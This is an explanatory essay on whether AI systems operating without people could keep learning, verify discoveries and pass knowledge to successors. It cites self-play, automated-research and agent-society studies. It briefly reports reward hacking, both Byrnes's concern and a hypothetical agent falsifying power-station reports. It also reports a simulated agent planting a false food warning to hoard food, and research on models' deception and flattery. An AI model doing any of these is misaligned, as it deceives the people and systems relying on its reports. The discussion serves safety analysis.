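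Continued training can also weaken a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. With standard methods, the networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than much simpler networks. This would be a serious problem for AI systems that had to keep adapting to ageing equipment, because a network could retain its old skills and still fail to learn how to handle a new fault.

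Dohare and colleagues kept networks learning by repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units to random values during training. These networks were far smaller than today's leading language models, so the experiments do not show how quickly the largest models would lose plasticity, or whether the same method would be enough to prevent it.

With more computing power, AI systems could avoid both problems by training a new network from random weights on the archive, the new observations and whatever synthetic data had passed a good check. A new network has no old skills to overwrite and no worn-out units. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new network in every generation of their language-model experiments, but their models were tiny. For a leading system, this would mean repeating the whole of pre-training, and AI systems on their own would have to find the computing power while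 their existing models continued to run the power stations and factories.

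## Whether AI systems can discover new knowledge without people

A model that retrains on its own unchecked output tends to get worse, but a good external check can reverse the decline. Retraining on checked output might also let AI systems discover things that no person ever knew. How much they could discover depends on where the check comes from, how long it takes and what resources it needs.

### Learning from checked attempts

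The basic method is to have a model generate many candidate answers, test them, and train the model on those that pass, so its original training data doesn't need to contain the answers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 1% of its attempts. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer (1 − 0.99^300), but it may need the test to identify which one is correct. Training on that answer makes similar ones more likely, so the model might succeed in 2% of its attempts next time and later move on to harder problems.

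The method fails on problems the model almost never solves. With a success rate of one in a million, 300 attempts would include a correct answer only about 0.03% of the time, so the model would usually have no correct answer to learn from. People or the system itself must therefore find difficult problems that the model can sometimes solve.

Harder problems also need stricter checks. Suppose a check passes all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 1% of the time, about half of the answers that pass are correct. On a harder problem, where the model is right 0.01% of the time, only about 1% of the answers that pass are correct, and the model would mostly be training on wrong answers. This is why a loose check, such as whether a program compiles, gives so little protection in recursive training.

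### What AlphaZero worked out from the rules

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known example of learning without human data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network started with random weights, and the program learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. This search often found a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, the program scored the result according to the rules. Training then adjusted the network to predict that result and to prefer the moves the search had favoured, which improved later searches.

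AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. Stockfish relied on features and rules of thumb that experts had refined by hand. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. It had also found the 12 most popular human openings by itself.

People gave AlphaZero the rules of each game but no example games. It used the rules to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. People also designed the learning method, matched the network's structure to the grid of the board, capped the length of games, and used the typical number of legal moves to decide how much the program should experiment. They supplied the 5,000 chips that generated the games.

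The rules are the most important item on this list because every fact about good chess follows from them. A program with enough computing power can work out those facts without observing anything. The laws of physics apply to a power station, but the condition of a particular weld can't be worked out from those laws alone, so a simulation could follow them perfectly and still be wrong about when the weld will crack.

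### A model that set its own problems

AlphaZero's developers chose its games, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) a language model made up its own problems as well as solving them. The problems were puzzles about short computer programs in which the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted a set of examples.

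Python, the programming language, ran each proposed program twice to check that it worked and gave the same result both times, then compared the model's answer with the true one. The model also earned a reward for setting useful puzzles. The reward was zero if it solved a puzzle every time or never, and otherwise 1 minus its success rate. A puzzle it solved once in eight attempts therefore earned 0.875, while one it solved seven times earned 0.125. This pushed the model towards puzzles that it could only just solve.

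The main experiment used a coding model with 7 billion weights. Its average score on standard coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training puzzle was about programs.

The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already been pre-trained, and people had built the Python interpreter, chosen the kinds of puzzle and written the prompts. They also supplied one example program, which returned its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

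The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1, which was similar in size but much weaker at the start, gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from training on human-written maths problems. Larger coding models gained more than smaller ones, and on tests similar to the training puzzles, the smallest seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps. The experiment shows that a model can improve its reasoning without new problems written by people, but not that it can do so indefinitely. It also does not show that a model can discover new knowledge, since people already knew the answers to the test questions.

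### The argument for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that learning from an agent's own experience will replace human data as the main source of progress. David Silver helped develop AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They also point out that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from that data. In their view, experience has no such limit, because an agent produces better training data as it improves.

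One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It later became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this method to the physical world. They say that an agent cannot discover a strategy its raters fail to appreciate when people rate its proposals in advance. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A materials agent's reward might depend on the measured strength of a sample, and a data centre agent's on the centre's energy consumption. Agents would also learn continuously over months or years.

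"Welcome to the Era of Experience" is a forecast and reports no new experiments. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning agents mastered simulations with clear rewards but never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. They believe today's technology is good enough for agents to do so if developers choose the right algorithms. AlphaProof is limited evidence for this, because a proof checker gives as clear a reward as the rules of chess.

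The main criticism of Silver and Sutton's essay concerns goals. They suggest that a neural network could turn a user's wishes into a reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's later complaints would correct it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement-learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make them obey or care about people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that developers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language, so he expects agents once again to satisfy a reward as written but defeat its purpose.

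Byrnes worries about what such agents would do to people, and his objection doesn't imply that they would be bad at learning. But a society of AI systems without people would have a version of the same problem, because Silver and Sutton's design depends on a user to notice when the reward has gone wrong. If agents earned rewards for the reported output of a power station, for example, one of them might learn to alter the reports. Other AI systems would have to catch it, using evidence that the agent could not alter.

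### Mathematics, where software can check the result

The clearest evidence that AI systems can find something new comes from mathematics. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, produced by an early version of its model Astra. Each result solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one. According to Quartz (2026), the problems had been open for at least ten years, and all ten proofs have complete machine-checked versions in Lean, a proof checker.

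These checks replace work that experts used to do. In February, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its attempts at ten research-level problems were hard to verify without expert review. In August, software could check every step. An expert still had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean meant the same as the original problem, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

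People chose the problems for the August results. According to OpenAI's announcement, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, they also used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. The model then wrote the Lean versions. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charges for an earlier model. The programmer Willison (2026), who read this as the cost of each solution, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. The failure rate would matter for planning a research budget, but it does not affect the validity of the ten proofs.

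Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, have announced mathematical advances made by AI. Such results refute the strong claim that models can only pass on what people already know, but they do not meet Gopnik's test, which requires new experiments.

### Automated research with a score

Experiments on AI models are somewhat closer to ordinary science, because nobody can deduce the results in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get round safety training.

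For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Raising a test result from 40% to 70%, for instance, would close half the gap to 100%. The program took the geometric mean of the test scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on only one. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

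The best-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the team let agents improve their score on only one test, the gains did not carry over in this way. Using several different checks seems to have mattered, and people chose all of them.

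The researchers also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted ideas but could not revise them after seeing results, whereas the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The success on unseen tests is stronger evidence, because luck on one set of tests would not usually carry over to another.

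The team also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. People had defined the problem and built the tests, but their suggestions about how to solve it made no measurable difference.

### Research without a score

The same model did much worse when nobody gave it a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two finished but unpublished AI papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that works on tables of data could detect that new data differed from earlier data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing for experiments, and web access.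 The original authors then graded its paper as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' but dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial data sets. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals that might have revealed a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

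Feedback from AI reviewers did little to improve the agents' drafts. The reviewers included a separate copy of the model, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Many of its objections matched those the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

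The agents were good at the practical work. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The reviewers found some minor results interesting, and the team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

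Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in a standard test in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Reproduced results can be checked against the known originals. Anthropic adds that public tests like this cannot show how much AI speeds up research inside a company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, one future Anthropic considers is that AI systems do most of the development while people still set the direction.

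A machine society would need the judgement that these agents lacked, even though it would have no use for conference papers. An agent investigating a series of turbine failures, for example, would have to decide which explanations to test, notice when a test was too small to rule one out, and start again if its approach was wrong. Good engineering would not make up for dropping the right explanation after one poor test.

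### What different checks cost

The contrast between the two studies suggests that progress without people would be very uneven, because it would depend on how quickly the systems could find out whether they were right.

| Question | What provides the answer | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Which chess moves win? | The rules | 44 million games in nine hours, in AlphaZero's training |
| What will this short program output? | A Python interpreter | Usually a fraction of a second |
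| Does this training method make a model more honest? | Tests that people designed | About 30 minutes of training, plus scoring |
| Is this new alloy stronger? | A machine that pulls a sample until it breaks | Making the sample and running the test |
| Is this research worth publishing? | Experts on the question | Days of an expert's time for each paper |
| What does a drug do over decades of use? | The health of the people who take it | Decades |

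Computing power speeds up the first three but does much less for physical tests. Anthropic used the drug example to show that even AI systems that design their own successors could not speed up everything. A machine society would have no patients, but it would face the same problem when testing cables and dams. If a new seal was meant to last ten years, testing a thousand copies at once would give a much more reliable answer than testing one, but it would still take ten years.

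Engineers shorten tests of how parts age by making the conditions harsher, for instance by running a seal hotter than normal. This works only if heat causes the same kind of damage as age, which somebody has to check by comparing the results with seals that have aged naturally. Similarly, an agent can try a million designs in a simulation, but it will learn the simulator's mistakes along with the physics.

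Expert judgement is slow and unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. An AI system could therefore match human reviewers without being perfect. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's study rejected both of the weak papers they were given, but they had no strong papers to judge, so the result does not show whether they recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

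### Why old knowledge needs new observations

A proof stays valid, but knowledge of a changing world goes out of date even when it is copied perfectly, as in Le's example of the power station. AI systems could not work out how much had changed by reasoning from old records alone.

Silver and Sutton write that an agent without contact with the world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They illustrate this with the history of physics. An agent that had learned to reason only from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by making predictions, running experiments and revising their ideas.

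One proposal is for agents to keep a "world model", which predicts the result of each action. The agent compares the prediction with what its sensors record and uses the difference to correct the model. If a bearing consistently vibrates more than the model predicts, the agent can detect before the bearing fails that its knowledge is out of date.

Changes in the rate of rare events take longer to detect. Suppose that 2% of pumps of a certain kind fail each year, and that ageing doubles the rate to 4%. With 100 pumps, the expected number of failures rises from two to four, but chance alone often moves the yearly count by one or two, so the systems could easily miss the change for several years. With 1,000 pumps, the expected number rises from 20 to 40, well beyond the usual variation of four or five. A small machine society would therefore be slower to notice that its knowledge was out of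 date, even if it had a sensor on every machine.

Sensors also cannot always show why something has changed. If pumps fail more often in summer, the cause could be heat or heavier use. To find out, an agent would have to run some pumps hot at a normal load and others cool at a heavy one. It would need robots, or at least machinery it could control, to set up the test.

An automated laboratory would investigate many questions at once. Software would choose an experiment, robots would prepare the sample, and instruments would measure it. The software would then use the result to choose the next experiment. Silver and Sutton mention agents that monitor environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. In chemistry and materials science, such a laboratory could check AI systems' claims by experiment, as a proof checker checks proofs in mathematics,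 and produce new data that did not come from a model. AI systems could also use it to recover industrial know-how that nobody had written down.

The laboratory would need maintenance because its chemicals would run out, its robots would wear out, and its instruments would drift. A thermometer that has drifted two degrees too high gives the same reading as an accurate one in a room two degrees warmer. To tell the difference, the AI systems would need to check it against a reference, such as a second instrument of a different kind or the melting point of a pure substance. Technicians now make these checks on a regular schedule. If AI systems stopped making them, the data they collected would gradually become wrong.

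## Whether AI agents can pass knowledge to their successors

Results from an automated laboratory are of lasting use only if later AI systems can learn them. An AI system could pass on its knowledge by copying its weights or by leaving an external record, such as a manual. A society of AI systems that relied only on copying weights might lose its skills when its hardware or the design of its models changed.

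### Copying weights and leaving records

Copying a model's weights gives its successor everything the model learned, including skills that nobody could describe, but it also passes on the errors. If a model has learned to turn a certain valve the wrong way, every copy will do the same, and the mistake is much harder to find and correct among billions of weights than in a manual.

A network with different layers can't use a model's file of weights, because each weight belongs to one particular connection. The old network can run on new chips if somebody adapts the software and the chips have enough memory. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. If a damaged industry could make only chips with 8 gigabytes each, one copy would need at least 100 of them.

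A model with a new design could instead train on the old model's answers, just as developers already train small models to imitate large ones. This carries the risks of retraining on model output. It also works only while the old model still runs, and it transfers only the knowledge that someone thinks to ask about.

A written procedure, a drawing or a table of measurements has none of these limits, because any system that can read it can use it. But a record contains only what its author noticed and wrote down, and the reader has to understand it. Software teams have this problem when the people who knew how a program worked have left.

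AI systems would need some records even if their design never changed, because what agents learn on the job is not stored in their weights without further training.

### Learning by watching a predecessor

Agents can also learn from a predecessor's behaviour, without its weights or any written record. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that reinforcement-learning agents can accumulate skill over generations this way. Each new agent worked alongside the best agent of the previous generation and could see what it did. The new agent was rewarded for doing the task well but not for imitation, so it could copy as much or as little as the task required.

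In the first of three tasks, agents had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In the second, they had to visit goals in the right order on a 49-square grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In the third, they had to find a short route through a set of cities without being able to see where all of them were.

Cook and colleagues tried two kinds of generation. In the short kind, the agents' weights were fixed, and each agent built up a temporary memory of a new problem over several attempts. In the long kind, every generation started from random weights and went through a full training run. The researchers compare the short kind to gaining knowledge and the long kind to gaining a skill.

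Newcomers could always see their predecessor at first, then less and less often, and finally not at all. This made them learn to work alone, and the next generation could learn from them only if they did that well.

The balance between imitation and independent learning was delicate. To prepare agents for the short generations, the team trained them beside a demonstrator program that had the answers but made deliberate mistakes. If it made very few, the agents relied on it too heavily and explored too little, and if it made too many, they never learned to learn from others. The grid task needed a demonstrator that was more accurate than the one for the digit task but still imperfect. Even with this training, each generation on the grid usually did slightly worse in its last attempt or two, when its predecessor was rarely or never in view.

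Cook and colleagues counted this as accumulation only if the generations beat a single agent with the same total experience. If five generations each trained for a million steps, for example, the single agent would train for five million.

Agents that built on earlier generations outperformed a single long-lived agent on all three tasks. With full retraining on the digit task, agents with just one generation before them beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. On the grid task, the accumulating agents beat an agent whose single run was as long as four generations. On the route task, they overtook the long-lived agent after two generations, but later generations added little.

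The researchers think the long-lived agent did worse because it settled too early on what it learned first. Resetting the last two layers of its network helped, and combining resets with generations helped more. This early settling, like the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found, is a reason for an AI society to replace its models from time to time, provided the new ones have something good to learn from.

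The tasks were tiny, and each gave an exact score immediately. A program outside the agents used that score to pick the best member of each generation as the next teacher, which matches the assumption in Henrich's model that learners can identify the best expert. Choosing between two agents with different ways of maintaining a dam would be harder. Learning by watching also requires a working predecessor, so it would not help a society recover a skill after the last system that had it was gone.

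### What newcomers can learn from the record alone

In the June 2026 preprint *Time Without Death*, Canhui Liu, a computer scientist at University College London, tested what is left for newcomers when there is no predecessor to copy or watch. Liu argues that people teach and keep records because they die and their children are born knowing nothing. AI systems that can copy themselves don't have this problem, so they may never develop these habits.

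The agents in the main experiment were simple learning programs, not language models. Each tried to match a hidden string of ones and zeros by making small changes and checking the score. An agent could hold what it had learned internally, and there was also a shared external store of limited size that newcomers could read. Liu kept the task, learning method, population size, turnover and computing power the same, and changed only what happened when an agent died:

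- Copying: the agent's skill passed intact to its successor, and nothing went into the store.
- Loss: the skill disappeared, the successor started with no knowledge, and only what the dead agent had put in the store survived.
- No succession: each successor started from scratch.

The populations improved over the generations under copying and under loss. With no succession, they stopped improving.

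Liu then gave a new group of untrained agents only the external store. Random guessing gets about half of a string of ones and zeros right, so a score of 0.50 means the new agents had learned nothing.

| What happened at death | Score of the population's own agents | Score of newcomers with only the record |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | about 0.93 | about 0.50 |
| Loss | about 0.92 | about 0.93 |

The population that passed on its knowledge through copies was as capable as the one whose agents lost their skills at death, but its knowledge was useless to anyone who could not load the copies. The other population had left a record that newcomers could use to match experienced agents.

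This result is much less surprising than it looks from the scores, because Liu built the difference into the simulation. The program never had the copying agents write anything, so they left an empty store and their successors had nothing in it to learn from. Liu acknowledges this and explains that the three regimes were meant to reflect how such systems differ in practice. But copying doesn't prevent record-keeping, and an AI society could do both.

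In a second version of the experiment, the tendency to keep records could evolve. Agents inherited it, keeping records took effort, and agents that scored better had more offspring. On average, the trait became no more common under loss than under copying. Under loss, record-keepers had a modest advantage at one level of difficulty but none at a neighbouring level. Liu argues that newcomers could relearn the task within their own lifetimes, so a record was rarely worth the effort of making it. Records might be more useful for skills that take longer than one lifetime to rediscover, as chip-making surely would, but this experiment only weakly supports that idea.

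Liu also tested whether agents would give something up to help a successor. The agents first watched other agents die, some of which had left something for their successors. They learned the pattern equally well whether or not they could be copied. But agents that faced permanent loss gave something up to provide for a successor about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% for agents that could be copied. If real AI systems behaved the same way, those with reliable backups would neglect their records until the backups failed.

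The largest group of agents connected by descent or learning made up about 4% of the population under copying and about 97% under loss with a shared record. This gap is partly a matter of definition, since the program counted all newcomers who learned from the shared record as one lineage. But it also reflects a real advantage of records, because one good manual can serve every reader, while a copied skill stays with the systems that can run the copy.

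All of this comes from one author's preprint and a very simple simulation, so the figures are weak evidence of how language models would behave. The newcomer test is more useful. An AI society could regularly give its manuals and logs to a model of a different design, with no access to the old weights, and see whether that model could run a pump or a furnace. If the model failed, the society would learn which knowledge existed only in the old weights while it still had them.

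### Language-model agents that left notes

Language-model agents start with much human knowledge, including what a manual or a noticeboard is for. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, examined whether agents would build on one another's notes when each agent had a short lifespan.

Twenty agents started in a simulated world of 2,500 squares. Each turn they could move, eat, send a message, give or take energy, or produce offspring. They died when they ran out of energy or after 100 turns. All of them used the same language model, and its weights never changed. In the standard set-up, each agent could carry only a short private memory from one turn to the next. Agents could also leave written notes, called artifacts, which other agents could read, edit, move or destroy, and which could remain after their author died.

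The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 turns per run. The table gives the averages for six of the versions.

| Version | Turns before the run ended | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, a little guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents could write notes but never read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |
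| Agents saw the last 20 turns instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents saw the last 20 turns | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

Accumulation was clearest in the standard version, where agents repeatedly extended and combined earlier notes. In one run, the first proposals to cooperate grew into a formal scheme for sharing energy, then into a master plan that used other agents' maps of food. The average run lasted almost 17 full lifetimes, so most of the agents that worked on such notes had never met the agents that first wrote them.

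The creative populations wrote the most notes per agent and died out first. They wrote instead of looking for food and hardly reproduced, so the average population barely outlived its founders' maximum lifespan. Populations in which each note used 10 units of energy, a fifth of an agent's starting energy, also died out quickly. A longer memory seems to have hurt as well. The researchers suggest that it gave the agents too much to process and made their decisions less stable. If so, it would be better to keep knowledge in notes that agents read when they need them.

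The evidence that notes accumulated is stronger than the evidence that they helped. The populations that could not read notes survived longest, which the researchers think may be because they had less to attend to. Populations with readable notes did cooperate and divide labour more. Food locations changed quickly, and agents could find food by looking around, so there may have been little worth writing down for the next generation. A power station would be a better test, because its operators can't learn most of what they need to know by looking around.

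The main measure of accumulation also depends on how long a population lasts. The researchers used another language model to judge which notes had influenced which, then counted the notes in the longest chain of influence in each run. These chains averaged 175 notes in the standard version and 102 in the version with plentiful food, but the standard populations lasted about four times as long. Per turn, the chains grew more than twice as fast where food was plentiful. Many links may also have been trivial, since most notes in every version scored zero for novelty.

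Some notes were deliberately false. One agent posted a warning that food was sparse in the south, and its private reasoning showed that it wanted to keep others away and have the food for itself. Written records can therefore spread their authors' lies, as well as the kind of honest mistakes that copying a model spreads. Newcomers would need some way to check important records against reality before relying on them.

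The experiment did not test how a successor running on a different model would interpret the notes. Every newcomer ran on the same model as the agents that wrote them, so a note that made sense to one agent was likely to make sense to all of them.

### What agents did on their own social network

Outside the laboratory, a far larger population used Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. People set up the agents, most of which ran on software called OpenClaw. The software started them every few hours to read, post and comment, and kept their memory between visits. Within weeks, Moltbook claimed to have more than two million agents.

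*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treated the site as a place where agents learn from one another, and some posts fit that description. One agent explained how it had built a tool that turned a doctor's email newsletter into a podcast. Another reported that a scan of 286 shared tools had found one that stole passwords. Agents elsewhere could install tools from a marketplace of more than 3,000. This marketplace is an external record, since a tool can work for an agent that had no part in making it.

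But the agents had few discussions in which they could improve on such contributions. About 93% of comments responded directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents made roughly nine statements for every question. The average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first eleven days to 1.7 in the third week, when more than half of the posts got none. The platform had removed most of the spam by then, so spam alone does not explain the lack of comments.

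In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that agents influenced one another. After agents commented on a post, their own posts were no closer to its subject than before. Agents also didn't write more of what had earned them approval. The team then published 45 posts asking for the most influential users or the most notable posts. Only fifteen got any comments, and only one got recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts, which suggests that the agents had no shared memory they could consult.

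In April, the same three researchers and four others tested the site more directly by posting hard exam questions, problems whose clues were spread over several contributors, and simple counting games (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Superminds Test*). Group discussion did worse on the hard questions than a leading model working alone. Most of the problems with scattered clues got no answer, but agents that did reply often combined the clues correctly. Lack of any reason to take part was evidently a bigger obstacle than lack of ability.

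*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more favourable reading. It analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities. But these patterns describe how activity and attention are distributed, and a crowd can reproduce them without learning anything. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the exchanges were a superficial imitation of human ones or a different kind of social behaviour.

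It is also unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. A security failure revealed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed to have, and that people could post directly as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish the agents' own activity from human intervention. An agent left to its schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who intervenes makes those intervals less regular. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average. An agent that posted every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, would score 0.25.

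Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li counts the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by people. The rest were unclear. He also traced six phenomena that had attracted worldwide attention, such as an invented religion and manifestos against humanity, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is indirect evidence of human involvement, because a technical fault can also make an agent post irregularly, and a person can write posts that go out on schedule. Li's other signs, such as advertising language, did not match the timing scores. His best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular agents made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. Even the regular agents depended on people, who had chosen their personalities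 and paid for their computing.

Moltbook therefore provides good evidence that agents can share tools and warnings, but little evidence that they collectively build on what they share. The site may be a poor guide to how agents would behave with work to do, since nothing depended on whether they answered one another. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) contrasts Moltbook's agents with others that had a hard shared task, a constraint and a real stake in the outcome. Those agents coordinated and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Agents that had to keep a power station running would be in a similar position, but they would also have to leave records that their successors could use.

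## Keeping data and software working

Weights and written records are both computer files. To keep using them, a society of AI systems would need disks that still held the data, chips that calculated correctly and software that still ran on its machines.

### How stored files decay

Data centres keep much of their data on hard disks, which store it as magnetised spots on spinning platters. When a disk's motor or reading head breaks, everything on it may be lost. The storage company Backblaze publishes failure rates for its own disks, of which it had about 344,000 in 2025. The rate was 1.55% in 2024, 1.36% in 2025 and 1.24% in early 2026, and the average over all its records is 1.30%. At the 2025 rate, somebody has to replace about 13 of Backblaze's disks a day.

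A few bits, the ones and zeros that make up a file, can also flip on a disk that still works. The harm depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as 16 bits in a format called bfloat16. Flipping the least important bit changes a weight of 0.5 to about 0.504, which would hardly matter. Flipping the most important bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin the model's output.

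Software detects such errors with a checksum, a short number that it calculates from all the bits in a file and stores separately. If a later calculation gives a different number, the file has changed. A simple checksum shows which of several copies is still good, but it cannot repair a damaged one.

### Why repairs matter more than extra copies

Suppose AI systems keep a copy of a model's weights on each of three disks. Each disk has a 1.5% chance of failing in any year, and nothing replaces the ones that fail. A disk has a 0.985^50, or about 47%, chance of surviving 50 years, so it has about a 53% chance of failing in that time. The chance that all three fail is 0.53³, or about 15%.

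If a robot replaces each failed disk within a week and copies the weights onto the new one, the weights are lost only if the other two disks also fail during that week. One of the three disks fails about 0.045 times a year (3 × 0.015), and each remaining disk has a chance of about 0.00029 of failing in a given week (0.015/52). The yearly chance of losing the weights is therefore about 0.045 × 0.00029², or four in a billion.

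| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy in 50 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, no repairs | 15% | 86% |
| Ten copies, no repairs | 0.2% | 61% |
| Three copies, each failure repaired after a year | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Three copies, each failure repaired after a week | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1.3 million |

Extra copies without repairs only postpone the loss. Even slow repairs to three disks work better than ten disks that nobody looks after.

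These figures assume that disks fail at a constant rate and independently of one another, and Backblaze's data show that both assumptions are optimistic. At the end of 2025, one disk model, about seven and a half years old, was failing at a rate of 10.29% a year. At 10% a year, there is about a 98% chance that three unrepaired copies would all be lost within 50 years. All 1,073 of these disks appear to have been in one place, and Backblaze suspected that vibration was harming them. A Toshiba model's failure rate had reached 16.95% in the previous quarter, which Backblaze linked to work on the disks' firmware (their built-in software). Copies that share a building or a disk model can therefore fail together, so AI systems would be safer keeping copies on different equipment in different places.

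The calculation also assumes that the system detects each failure at once. A broken disk is obvious, but a flipped bit stays hidden until software reads the file. If the software checked each file only once a year, damage could go unrepaired for a year, however quickly the robot worked. The robot would also need a supply of new disks.

### Chips that give wrong answers

A checksum cannot detect a mistake a processor made before the file was saved, because the software would calculate a valid checksum for the wrong data. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware gives a wrong result without a crash, a warning or an entry in the error log.

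Facebook began investigating the problem in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company had found hundreds of processors with such faults. It gives the example of a processor that multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 5, but only under certain conditions. Engineers could reproduce these errors, which came from the chips themselves rather than from radiation flipping bits at random. Running a calculation twice on the same chip may therefore give the same wrong answer twice, so a reliable comparison needs a second chip.

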